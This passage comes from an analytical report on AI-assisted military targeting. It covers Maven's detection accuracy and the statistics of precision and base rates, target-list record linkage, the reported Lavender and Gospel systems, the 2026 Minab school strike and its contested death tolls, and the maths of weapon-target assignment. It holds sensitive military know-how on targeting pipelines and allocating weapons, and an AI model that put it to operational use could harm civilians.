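Precision also depends on what share of the vehicles in an area are military. If the same model searched a depot where half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, it would flag 4,500 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, a precision of 98 per cent. Precision measured on a training range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a town full of delivery lorries.

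Errors become a bigger problem when software searches for individuals. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, claims to hold 2 billion images of faces from Russian social media and has offered its services to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues say the system's reliability is unclear. If it wrongly matched only one image in ten million, a search through all 2 billion would return about 200 wrong matches.

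Base rates may also explain why two accounts of Maven's early performance differ. Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One, reported that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building. Kraus gives an early error rate of more than half. Both could be true if they used different measures. The model in the invented district, for example, has a recall of 90 per cent, but most of its detections are wrong.

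The software could still be useful despite its poor precision. During a live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. For troops on the ground, one such find may justify many false alarms if someone has time to dismiss them.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a thermal camera has the same error rates as the first sensor, and the software shows a box only when both detect a vehicle. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely, the thermal camera confirms 81 of the 90 true detections and about 4 (2 per cent) of the 198 false ones. Precision rises from 31 to 95 per cent, but the system misses nine more vehicles.

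Real errors are seldom so independent. A heavy lorry with a hot engine may look like an armoured vehicle in both pictures. If half of the false alarms come from such lookalikes and both sensors misidentify them every time, about 101 false alarms remain and precision reaches only 45 per cent. If the second sensor repeats every error of the first, precision does not improve at all.

| Rule for showing a box | Military vehicles found | False alarms | Precision |
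|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| One sensor, higher threshold (invented rates: 70% recall, 0.2% false alarms) | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Either of two sensors, independent errors | 99 | 392 | 20% |
| Both sensors, independent errors | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Both sensors, half of false alarms shared | 81 | 101 | 45% |
| Both sensors, identical errors | 90 | 198 | 31% |

Whether two sources are independent depends on why each one fails. Radar works through cloud that blocks an ordinary camera, so bad weather is unlikely to defeat both at once, but two cameras under the same cloud will probably fail together. Two models trained on the same faulty labels will share errors even if different companies built them. A hundred video frames of one lorry, run through one model, are close to a single piece of evidence. A platform that shows "confirmed by three sources" is therefore of little use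 to an officer who does not know how the sources could be wrong together.

### Where the Maven percentages come from

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg's reporting in early 2024 and have circulated mostly through summaries. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. An article carried by Nordot specifies that the task was to identify a tank, and adds that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow.

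Identifying a tank "84% of the time" seems to mean recall, that is, soldiers recognised 84 of every 100 tanks in the pictures. It could also mean that they judged 84% of all the pictures correctly. Neither summary gives the number of pictures or false alarms, so nobody can work out from them how many of Maven's boxes would have been wrong in a given district. The figures also cover only recognition, not whether a tank was in working order, whose it was or how precisely the software located it.

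In October 2021 remarks reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the same corps's work on AI targeting, said that in a recent test the software alone had reached 44 per cent and people alone about 85 per cent. These figures may not be comparable with the later ones, because the magazine calls the 44 per cent "precision" and the later tank figure reads like recall. If they are comparable, the software improved from 44 to 60 per cent while people stayed level. Manson also told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, and the corps's figures for its own soldiers may be the closest thing to one.

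No newer percentage of this kind appears to be public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy" but gives no figure. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the delay in processing images had fallen by 80 per cent in a year. He called processing speed the best measure of how a year had gone, although speed does not show how reliable the yellow boxes are.

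The NGA has also begun to accredit vision models against formal criteria, and MeriTalk reported in 2025 that two had passed, one of them from Maven. Accreditation shows that a model met a standard, but outsiders can't tell from it how often the model is wrong. Even a published score would soon be out of date, because models change. The Department of Defense (2025) warns in a testing guidebook that developers change AI systems so often that evaluators struggle to generalise from any particular test.

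### Unfamiliar ground, weather and decoys

A model learns the background along with the object. Much of Maven's early training footage came from the Middle East, where vehicles stood out against sand. Manson says that when the US military tried the algorithms in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower.

Detection scores collapsed similarly in Ukraine in 2022, to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow, and they could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for judging damage. The Americans collected new satellite images of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had Microsoft, Amazon and others retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. The scores then began to recover, but Manson gives no final figure. Tanks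 lined up on a road are among the easiest to find, so the recovery may have been smaller for vehicles under trees.

Retraining has to wait until someone has gathered and labelled new images. Manson points out that this delay matters most in the opening days of a war, when a force that relies on AI for speed may have models that were never trained on images of the enemy's equipment in that season.

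In civilian research, too, detectors score highly on standard benchmarks after training on thousands of labelled images, but no such collection exists for many objects, seasons and sensors. Researchers can fill the gap with software-generated images. These are easy to label because the software can record what it draws, but a network may learn quirks in them that real images lack. Researchers can only find out whether the synthetic images helped by testing the network on real images from the new setting.

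A change of sensor can degrade target recognition as much as a change of terrain. Since 2023 the United States has collected a huge amount of imagery of Chinese vessels, and officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. But on a small boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can break the tracking. Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want, and that recognition aboard drones has not yet succeeded.

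US planners have told Manson that they would accept more mistakes at sea than in a city, because civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone and nearly everything left in it would be hostile. This argument relies on the base rate, meaning the share of ships in the zone that are hostile. The invented example gives it some support, since the same model was right 98 per cent of the time at the depot and 31 per cent of the time in the district. But the argument holds only if the civilian ships have left. It also doesn't address the risk to the attacker's own vessels, which remain in the zone and which, Manson notes, the force would have to avoid hitting.

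Camouflage lowers both recall and precision, while decoys lower only precision. If camouflage cut the number of military vehicles found in the invented district from 90 to 45, the 198 false alarms would remain, and precision would fall to about 19 per cent. If the district instead contained 100 decoys and the model mistook 90 of them for military vehicles, it would still find the same 90 real ones, but precision would fall to about 24 per cent. A second sensor helps against a decoy that imitates only the look of a tank, but much less against one that also imitates its heat.

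### Evidence that models and teams have improved

Defenders of the software reply that these figures are old and that nobody intends it to work alone. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has "by all accounts" improved dramatically since 2024, but this judgement covers the whole platform, and CSIS gives no accuracy figure for its recognition models. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from SCSP, an American institute that studies technology and security, argues that computer vision is now good enough to automate imagery analysis but that institutions have not caught up. As of August 2026, it says, US intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people for this work. The reason could be institutional inertia, but it could also be that analysts have seen the error rates and distrust the software.

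There is better evidence for combining people and software. In the test that O'Callaghan described, analysts using software that marked possible targets scored above 95 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for people alone. The work took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes, because analysts could check the marked places instead of searching 700 square kilometres of imagery.

If analysts look only where the software points, they cannot find a target it missed, so the team's recall cannot exceed the software's. The software's 44 per cent and the team's 95 per cent therefore make more sense as precision, which is the magazine's own word for them. On that reading, the analysts were very good at rejecting false alarms, but the result does not show how many tanks the software missed. O'Callaghan ran the effort he was describing, and the magazine reports neither the number of images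 nor the terrain.

Scale is a stronger argument for the software than accuracy. The Modern War Institute's paper says that algorithms can exceed people at identifying objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy". Suppose analysts recognise 84 per cent of the tanks in the pictures they examine but have time for only a tenth of the pictures. If the tanks are spread evenly, the analysts find about 8 per cent of the total. Software that scans every picture finds far more, even if it recognises only 60 per cent of the tanks. But it also raises false alarms in the nine-tenths of the pictures that the analysts would not have examined, where tanks may be rarer, and people must then weed these out.

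How well they do this depends on how much time they have. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models arrived and 5,000 afterwards, and that at this pace the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. O'Callaghan's analysts had about an hour for their 700 square kilometres. Nobody has published a score for a team working at 5,000 targets a day.

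## Building and checking target lists

After an analyst accepts one of Maven's yellow boxes, the staff must still add the detection to a target list, with a position, a reason for attacking it and a priority. Many entries do not start from a detection. Entries for bases, headquarters and factories mostly come from databases that intelligence agencies have filled over decades, and a better recognition model does not help when an entry that was correct in 2012 is now out of date.

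### From record to nomination

Before anyone can rank targets, the staff needs to know which records describe the same thing. Suppose a satellite image shows the radar trailer at the edge of the town, and a database lists a radar of the same type 150 metres away. Both records may describe the same radar, or the database may describe another that was moved away years ago.

Statisticians who link civilian records, such as hospital files, compare two entries field by field. For each field, they work out how much more often it agrees when the records describe one thing than when they describe two. Take some invented figures. If the type agrees in 95 per cent of true pairs and 5 per cent of false ones, agreement on type multiplies the odds of a true pair by 19. If positions lie this close in 90 per cent of true pairs and 1 per cent of false ones, agreement on position multiplies the odds by 90.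 Provided the two fields are independent, the combined factor is:

19 × 90 = 1,710

This is less conclusive than it looks, because most of the pairs that software compares are unrelated. If one pair in 1,000 is a true match, the odds after the comparison are only about 1.7 to 1, a 63 per cent chance that the records belong together. Software that merged such pairs would attach the wrong history to a site more than a third of the time. The opposite mistake, a missed link, leaves two files on one place, so somebody reading one file never sees a warning in the other.

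Software can then score each file, for example by multiplying the target's value to the commander by the probability that the file is right and the probability that the target will still be there. With invented values, the radar might score 8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.6 and a barracks 5 × 0.95 × 1 = 4.75. The barracks ranks higher, although the commander values the radar more, because the radar may be moved. A staff that wanted to strike mobile targets before they left would give them extra points instead. Whoever writes the formula decides whether mobility lowers or raises a target's score, and an officer who sees only the ranking may not know about that choice.

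The staff validates the proposed target and compares its position with the no-strike list. A match means somebody has recorded a protected place there, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that there is none. A nearby school may be missing from the list or recorded at the wrong end of the street.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe the usual process for a fixed site. Central Command maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The most sensitive check for a changed building, software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel over time, is run only if a reviewer notices an anomaly and asks for it.

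### How a correct program picks a wrong target

None of these steps has to malfunction for a school to reach the top of the list. Suppose a database holds 1,000 military sites, analysts described every one correctly ten years ago, and one site in a hundred changes use each year. The number of wrong entries today is:

1,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 96

A program that ranks naval bases by importance will treat a former naval base as a current one if the database still labels it a naval base, because the program relies on that label. Engineers who tested the program against the same database would find no fault. The 96 errors would show up only if someone checked the 1,000 sites again.

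An age limit on entries would help, but it has to run from the date the site was last observed, and somebody has to record that date. Databases can hold several dates for the same site. If a clerk corrected the spelling of a base's name last month, the entry may show last month's date even though nobody has examined the base since 2013.

Agreement between sources can also hide an out-of-date record. If a source is right nine times in ten about whether a building is military, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, one report that the building is military makes the odds 9 to 1. Three such reports by people who looked separately make the odds 729 to 1 (9 × 9 × 9). If two of the three copied the first, the odds are still 9 to 1. An officer who mistakes the copies for separate sources will think the risk of error is about 1 in 730 when it is 1 in 10.

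Copied entries are easy to miss on a platform that combines as many feeds as Maven does. One database entry can supply a map layer, a target folder and a briefing, and a language model can then summarise all three as if they were separate sources that agreed. Coordinates that match to the last digit, or a shared misspelling, suggest a common origin. The sensors in the previous section could also fail together, but each one recorded the vehicle, while a copied entry adds no new observation.

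Old entries have long been a problem in US target lists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes the authoritative target database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

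### Gospel and Lavender

Outdated records are a problem when targeting people as well as buildings, because people change jobs, telephones and addresses. Israel's reported systems for the war in Gaza cover both. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) describes Gospel as a system that analyses buildings and terrain, and Lavender as one that holds information on thousands of Palestinians. Intelligence staff reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds verifying a target before authorising a strike.

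Most of the public detail about Lavender comes from the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, which published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in April 2024. According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's population and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Being in a chat group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could reportedly raise the score. Families displaced by war also change addresses, so a signal that works in peacetime may wrongly flag them during a conflict.

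People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, and the officers said that the threshold changed. They said the list held about 37,000 names at its peak. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90 per cent correct, after which the army approved wide use of the list. This is the source of the often-quoted 10 per cent error rate. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

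The sample measured precision, the share of flagged people who were militants, so it doesn't show how many militants Lavender missed. The result also applies to only one threshold, and a lower one would have added people with weaker evidence against them and probably raised the error rate. The result depends heavily on how the checkers decided who was a militant. If they used the same phone records that had produced the score, they could have repeated Lavender's mistakes and counted them as correct.

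At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers told +972 that they mainly used the 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or was using his old phone.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It has denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target individually. It has spoken more openly about Gospel, describing it as a tool that recommends targets for a person to assess.

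The two accounts of Lavender could describe the same software. A database that cross-references sources may also rank the people in it, and staff may treat a ranked list as approved regardless of the rules. The accounts differ mainly on how officers used the output. Outsiders cannot settle this because neither the sample behind the 10 per cent figure nor any log of the time officers spent on each name is public.

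### The school at Minab

There is more public evidence about a US strike in Iran, in which the error was in the record of one building. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack, the strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

The school had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and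 play markings.

That last description comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that an analyst detected changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which staffs use to develop targets. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, which is a more serious warning than a remark about construction. In both accounts, the people developing targets did not learn what the analyst had found, which is a missed link of the kind described above.

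People had other chances to correct the entry, but they reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because an image that old would date from about 2019, after the fence, the entrance and the painted playground had appeared. The image may have lacked detail or its reported age may be approximate, but it is also possible that the school was visible and nobody recognised it. In that case, newer pictures alone would not have prevented the strike.

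CNN's three sources also said that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency". According to The New Arab's summary, the sources believed this contributed directly to the strike.

Central Command officers drew up the site's coordinates using outdated data from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). Staff entered the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other potential targets. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work on such lists from hours to several minutes.

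The Pentagon has not disclosed who approved the strike or what evidence that person saw. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the optional vetting of intelligence on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and called their parents. One father collected his ten-year-old son and left two young relatives waiting, because they told him their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself, but its analysis of satellite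 images found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

### The number of dead

Iranian restrictions kept most foreign journalists out of the country, and no official list of names has appeared. Local officials, state media and outside researchers have produced different totals. Minab's general prosecutor gave the most detailed official breakdown in April. It lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of one of the teachers. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) repeats these figures. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, spent months matching names to open sources.

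| Whose count | Total dead | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| Airwars | 157 named; 157 to 168 in all | 123 | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 168 | No figure | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 182 (168 + 14 teachers) | 168 | The New Arab |
| Iranian authorities | At least 175 | No figure | Human Rights Watch |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
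| No source given | Over 170 | "Mostly students" | Klare |

The two versions of the state media figure probably come from one announcement. One report gives 168 as the total killed, and the other gives it as the number of children killed. Airwars offers the best evidence for a minimum because it has a name for each person it counts. Its count includes 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, which also makes it unlikely that 168 children were killed.

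Published death counts are copied from one another, much as target records are. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children, which matches the prosecutor's figures and is probably not a separate count. It also calls the school all-girls, and the legal publication Lawfare describes the dead as mainly schoolgirls. But the prosecutor counted more boys than girls, and the Associated Press describes boys and girls going to separate rooms.

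### What officials told Bloomberg and what is official

The best-known explanation of the strike comes from anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry. They told Bloomberg that the inquiry had found a series of preventable failures, and named outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule for finalising targets, deep cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on the AI in Maven. They said some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, but Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

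Their account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If a platform was issuing warnings about old intelligence, staff had reason to expect them, and the failure was to ignore them. If Maven gave no such warnings, staff may have taken the lack of warnings as a sign that the data was sound. Both reports could be true if the alerts appeared in another program, or if they concerned the age of entries in general and staff hoped Maven would find specific contradictions. Outsiders cannot resolve this, though the full inquiry might.

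Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users' understanding of a tool often differs from the contract. An officer who mistakenly believes that a check exists has less reason to carry it out, so the target can go unchecked.

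US officials have conceded very little on the record. Defense Secretary Hegseth said in the first week that the Pentagon was investigating and that "we, of course, never target civilian targets" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible (The Intercept, 2026), and months later he told reporters that he did not think it was the United States. Admiral Cooper, who commands Central Command, came closest to an admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, though that word does not confirm that an American missile hit the school.

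In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was part of a war crime of indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding.

As of 26 November, when O'Connor wrote, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike. The inquiry began in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the inquiry's report at least until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school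 strike past November midterms* carried that account along with the Pentagon's reply that it had no updates and the investigation was continuing. Bills in Congress would compel disclosure.

### Was the error human?

In March, former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. Analysts had built the target list, missed the new walls and either failed to find or failed to record a school that was publicly visible. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than a human-led process and a simple internet search might have been enough to find the school.

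Several specialists say the failure was in basic procedure. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on precision warfare and civilian harm, told The Intercept that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. Lawfare also attributes the problem to the Defense Department rather than to the use of AI.

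Public evidence supports this view about the origin of the error. The classification was wrong before staff put the site into Maven, and people had failed to correct it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far shows an AI system choosing the school by itself.

Critics of AI targeting mostly argue that its speed and scale make existing intelligence errors more dangerous. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that such systems amplify existing failures and make them routine. Defense One (2026) infers from the strike that Maven moves targets along faster than people can validate them. On this argument, the old entry might have stayed in a database for years without causing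 harm if software had not helped turn so many entries into a single day's target list.

More time for the same review might not have caught the mistake, since earlier reviewers had time and still left the entry as it was. A different kind of review might have caught it, such as looking up each site on public maps and business listings. If each lookup took an analyst ten minutes, 1,000 sites would take 167 hours, which 21 analysts could finish in an eight-hour day. That check would have taken little effort compared with the operation and would not have required slower software, but someone would have had to order it.

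This also weakens the claim that AI would have avoided the error. Maven already included language models that scan and summarise documents, and US forces had software for comparing satellite images, but neither prevented the strike. Albergotti's sources could not say whether anyone had asked for the image comparison. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

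Officials may also have motives for where they place blame, since blaming software protects an officer's colleagues and blaming analysts protects a former leader's programme. Albergotti's sources spoke within three weeks of the strike, while Bloomberg's later sources had worked on the inquiry, so the later account deserves more weight on what happened inside Central Command. It does not contradict the earlier one on the central point, which is that people left a wrong entry in the database and some of them then relied on a program to detect the error.

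### Rechecking intelligence with AI

Central Command has responded partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting from September 2026, says that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven platform. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command has added more open-source information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

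A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new review had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many targets were reviewed, how many alarms were false and how many errors the software missed. Engineers could measure the missed errors by testing the software on old entries for sites whose current use they had established separately, including former military buildings that are now schools.

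The independence of such a check depends mainly on its sources. If the software compares a target folder with the database staff copied it from, the two will match even if both are wrong. A current satellite image, a business listing or a school's own website provides separate evidence about the site. These sources are also imperfect, since a village clinic may have no website and an army can post a false listing. A language model that has already been given the target folder may also interpret an ambiguous building as military, so engineers would do better to have it describe the site before giving it the classification.

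Suppose the new check is run on the invented database, which had 96 wrong entries in 1,000. Suppose also that it catches 80 per cent of the errors when it has separate evidence, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 904 correct entries. With separate evidence for every entry, it would find 77 errors, leave 19 on the list and raise 90 false alarms. If it had to rely on copies of the old record for half of the wrong entries, it could catch only 38 errors and would leave 58, but the screen would show in both cases that every target had been through an AI review.

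Palantir supplies both the platform and the new review, so the same engineers' assumptions may shape both. A check by another company would reduce that risk unless it used the same data. Staff could also come to rely on the new review, as some reportedly relied on Maven before February, and they would have better reason than before to believe that a check exists.

Catching an error on a target list does not by itself correct the database entry that caused it. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets independently, and it cannot correct the authoritative intelligence databases. When the software flags a site as a possible school, a person has to confirm the finding, take the site off the list and get the database entry changed. If nobody changes the entry, the next staff to use the database will receive the same military classification. The analyst who noticed the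 changes at Minab in 2019 logged them, but the entry stayed the same for seven years.

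## Matching weapons to targets

Once a target is on the list, the staff must decide which weapons to use against it. They often cannot decide one target at a time, because a missile fired at a radar is no longer available for a fuel depot further down the list. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning, call the task of dividing a limited stock of weapons among several targets the weapon-target assignment problem. The problem predates machine learning, and today the calculation is usually less of an obstacle than getting reliable numbers to put into it.

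### The formula and a small example

In an early treatment, Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, noted how closely the problem resembles assigning staff to jobs, and showed that a simpler linear calculation usually comes close to the right answer. A year later denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling (1959), in *On Optimum Target Assignments*, defined the best assignment as the one that destroys the greatest expected value, meaning the average over many repetitions. All three worked for the missile maker Lockheed. Later researchers mostly state the same aim in reverse, as leaving the least expected value standing:

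minimise Σᵢ vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here i stands for a target and j for a type of weapon. The value of target i to the attacker is vᵢ. The probability that one weapon of type j destroys target i is pᵢⱼ, so the target survives it with probability 1 − pᵢⱼ. The plan consists of the numbers xᵢⱼ, each of which is the number of weapons of type j assigned to target i. These must be whole numbers, and their total for each weapon type cannot exceed the stock of that type. Π means multiplying the survival probabilities for one target, and Σ means adding the results for all targets.

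Take an invented case. Target A is the radar, worth 10 to the commander, and target B is a fuel depot worth 6. The force has three identical missiles, each with a probability of 0.6 of destroying its target. Two missiles on A and one on B leave an expected surviving value of:

10 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.4 = 1.6 + 2.4 = 4.0

No other plan does as well. But if analysts think A is only 50 per cent likely to be a real radar, its expected value falls to 5, and the best plan becomes one missile on A and two on B.

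| Plan | Surviving value if A is certainly real | If A is 50% likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Three on A | 6.64 | 6.32 |
| Two on A, one on B | **4.00** | 3.20 |
| One on A, two on B | 4.96 | **2.96** |
| Three on B | 10.38 | 5.38 |

The second missile should go to A rather than B only if the probability that A is a radar is above 60 per cent, the point at which the two targets have equal expected value. If a recognition model gives A a score of 0.65 and the software treats that score as a probability, it assigns two missiles to A. But if only half of the objects with that score are radars, the second missile should have gone to B.

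Doubt about a target's identity therefore changes the weapon plan, so a platform must show that doubt for an officer to understand the plan. An officer who knows that the commander cares most about the radar would be puzzled to see two missiles assigned to the depot. The officer might overrule a sound calculation, or approve it without learning that the radar could be a lorry.

Multiplying the survival probabilities assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) states this assumption for weapons fired in one volley. But two missiles with the same wrong coordinates will both miss. If every failure at A came from that cause, the second missile would add nothing, and the original plan would leave 6.4 instead of 4.0. Weapons can also interfere with each other, so *Weapon-Target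 Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) adds constraints to the formula.

### Why large cases are hard

A planner can compare the four plans in the table by hand. But with 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, ways to assign each weapon a target, and a computer checking a billion per second would need over three billion years to check them all. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) reports that Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is "at least weakly" NP-complete. No known method solves every case exactly in a time that stays manageable as the number of weapons and targets grows.

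The problem is easy when the weapons are identical. The planner assigns them one at a time, each to the target where it removes the most expected value. In the example, the first missile goes to A and removes 6, the second goes to B and removes 3.6, and the third goes to A and removes 2.4, which gives the best plan.

The same rule can fail badly when weapons differ. Suppose a heavy missile destroys the radar with probability 0.9 and a bunker with probability 0.8, while a light missile has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. Both targets are worth 10. The rule assigns the heavy missile to the radar, where it removes an expected value of 9 rather than 8, and leaves the light one for the bunker. The expected surviving value is then 10, whereas swapping the missiles would reduce it to 4.

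### Four ways to compute a plan

**Exact optimisation** finds the best plan and proves it is the best. A common method, branch and bound, splits the possible plans into groups, such as those that send the heavy missile to the radar and those that do not. For each group, it calculates a limit that no plan in the group can beat. If that limit is worse than a plan already found, the program discards the whole group without checking each plan in it.

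In 2007, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues wrote in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* that no existing exact method could solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods, which they had circulated in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (2003), solved cases of 80 against 80 exactly and came close to the best plan at 200 against 200. In *Weapon-target assignment problem* (2022), Andersen, Pavlikov and Toffolo found plans for 1,500 weapons and 1,000 targets within two hours that were provably within 2 per cent of the best. Bertsimas and Paskov, in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, report an exact method that scales to 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. These results are consistent with the 1986 proof, which concerns the hardest possible cases.

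**Heuristics** are rules of thumb that find a good plan quickly without proving it is the best. Assigning one weapon at a time is a heuristic when the weapons differ. *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, a thesis by Kline, a US Army captain, compares fast heuristics with branch and bound. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of plans, combine and alter the better ones, and repeat. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) runs one on graphics chips, on the grounds that military users typically need an answer within a few seconds.

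**Reinforcement learning** suits situations that change between shots. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) separates the static problem, in which values and probabilities stay fixed, from the dynamic one, in which planners update the pairings after each round. Waiting to see the results of the first round can greatly reduce the target value that survives. If the force in the example fires one missile at each target and saves the third for a target that survives, the expected surviving value drops from 4.0 to about 3.1. In 36 per cent of cases, the first two missiles destroy both targets and the third is not needed. The benefit of waiting depends on a correct assessment after the first round.

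A planner can work out such a policy on paper for two targets, but for hundreds, engineers can train a program in many simulated battles, rewarding it for the value it destroys and adjusting it towards the choices that brought higher rewards. The trained program produces answers quickly, but without proof that they are good, and its choices will reflect the simulator's errors. For example, if simulated missiles hit more often than real ones, the program will send too few.

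Language models can draft a course of action, a written plan for who attacks what, when and with what support. They can take in orders and restrictions that nobody has turned into numbers. But a model may write a plan without comparing it with the alternatives, and it may assign a missile the force does not have. In a safer design, the language model would translate the order into values and limits for an officer to check, and an optimiser would then assign weapons to targets.

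Computing power is no longer the main constraint on solving the static problem, and a force can solve it without what is now called AI. Machine learning is more useful when the situation keeps changing or the inputs are in prose.

### What the Air Force tested

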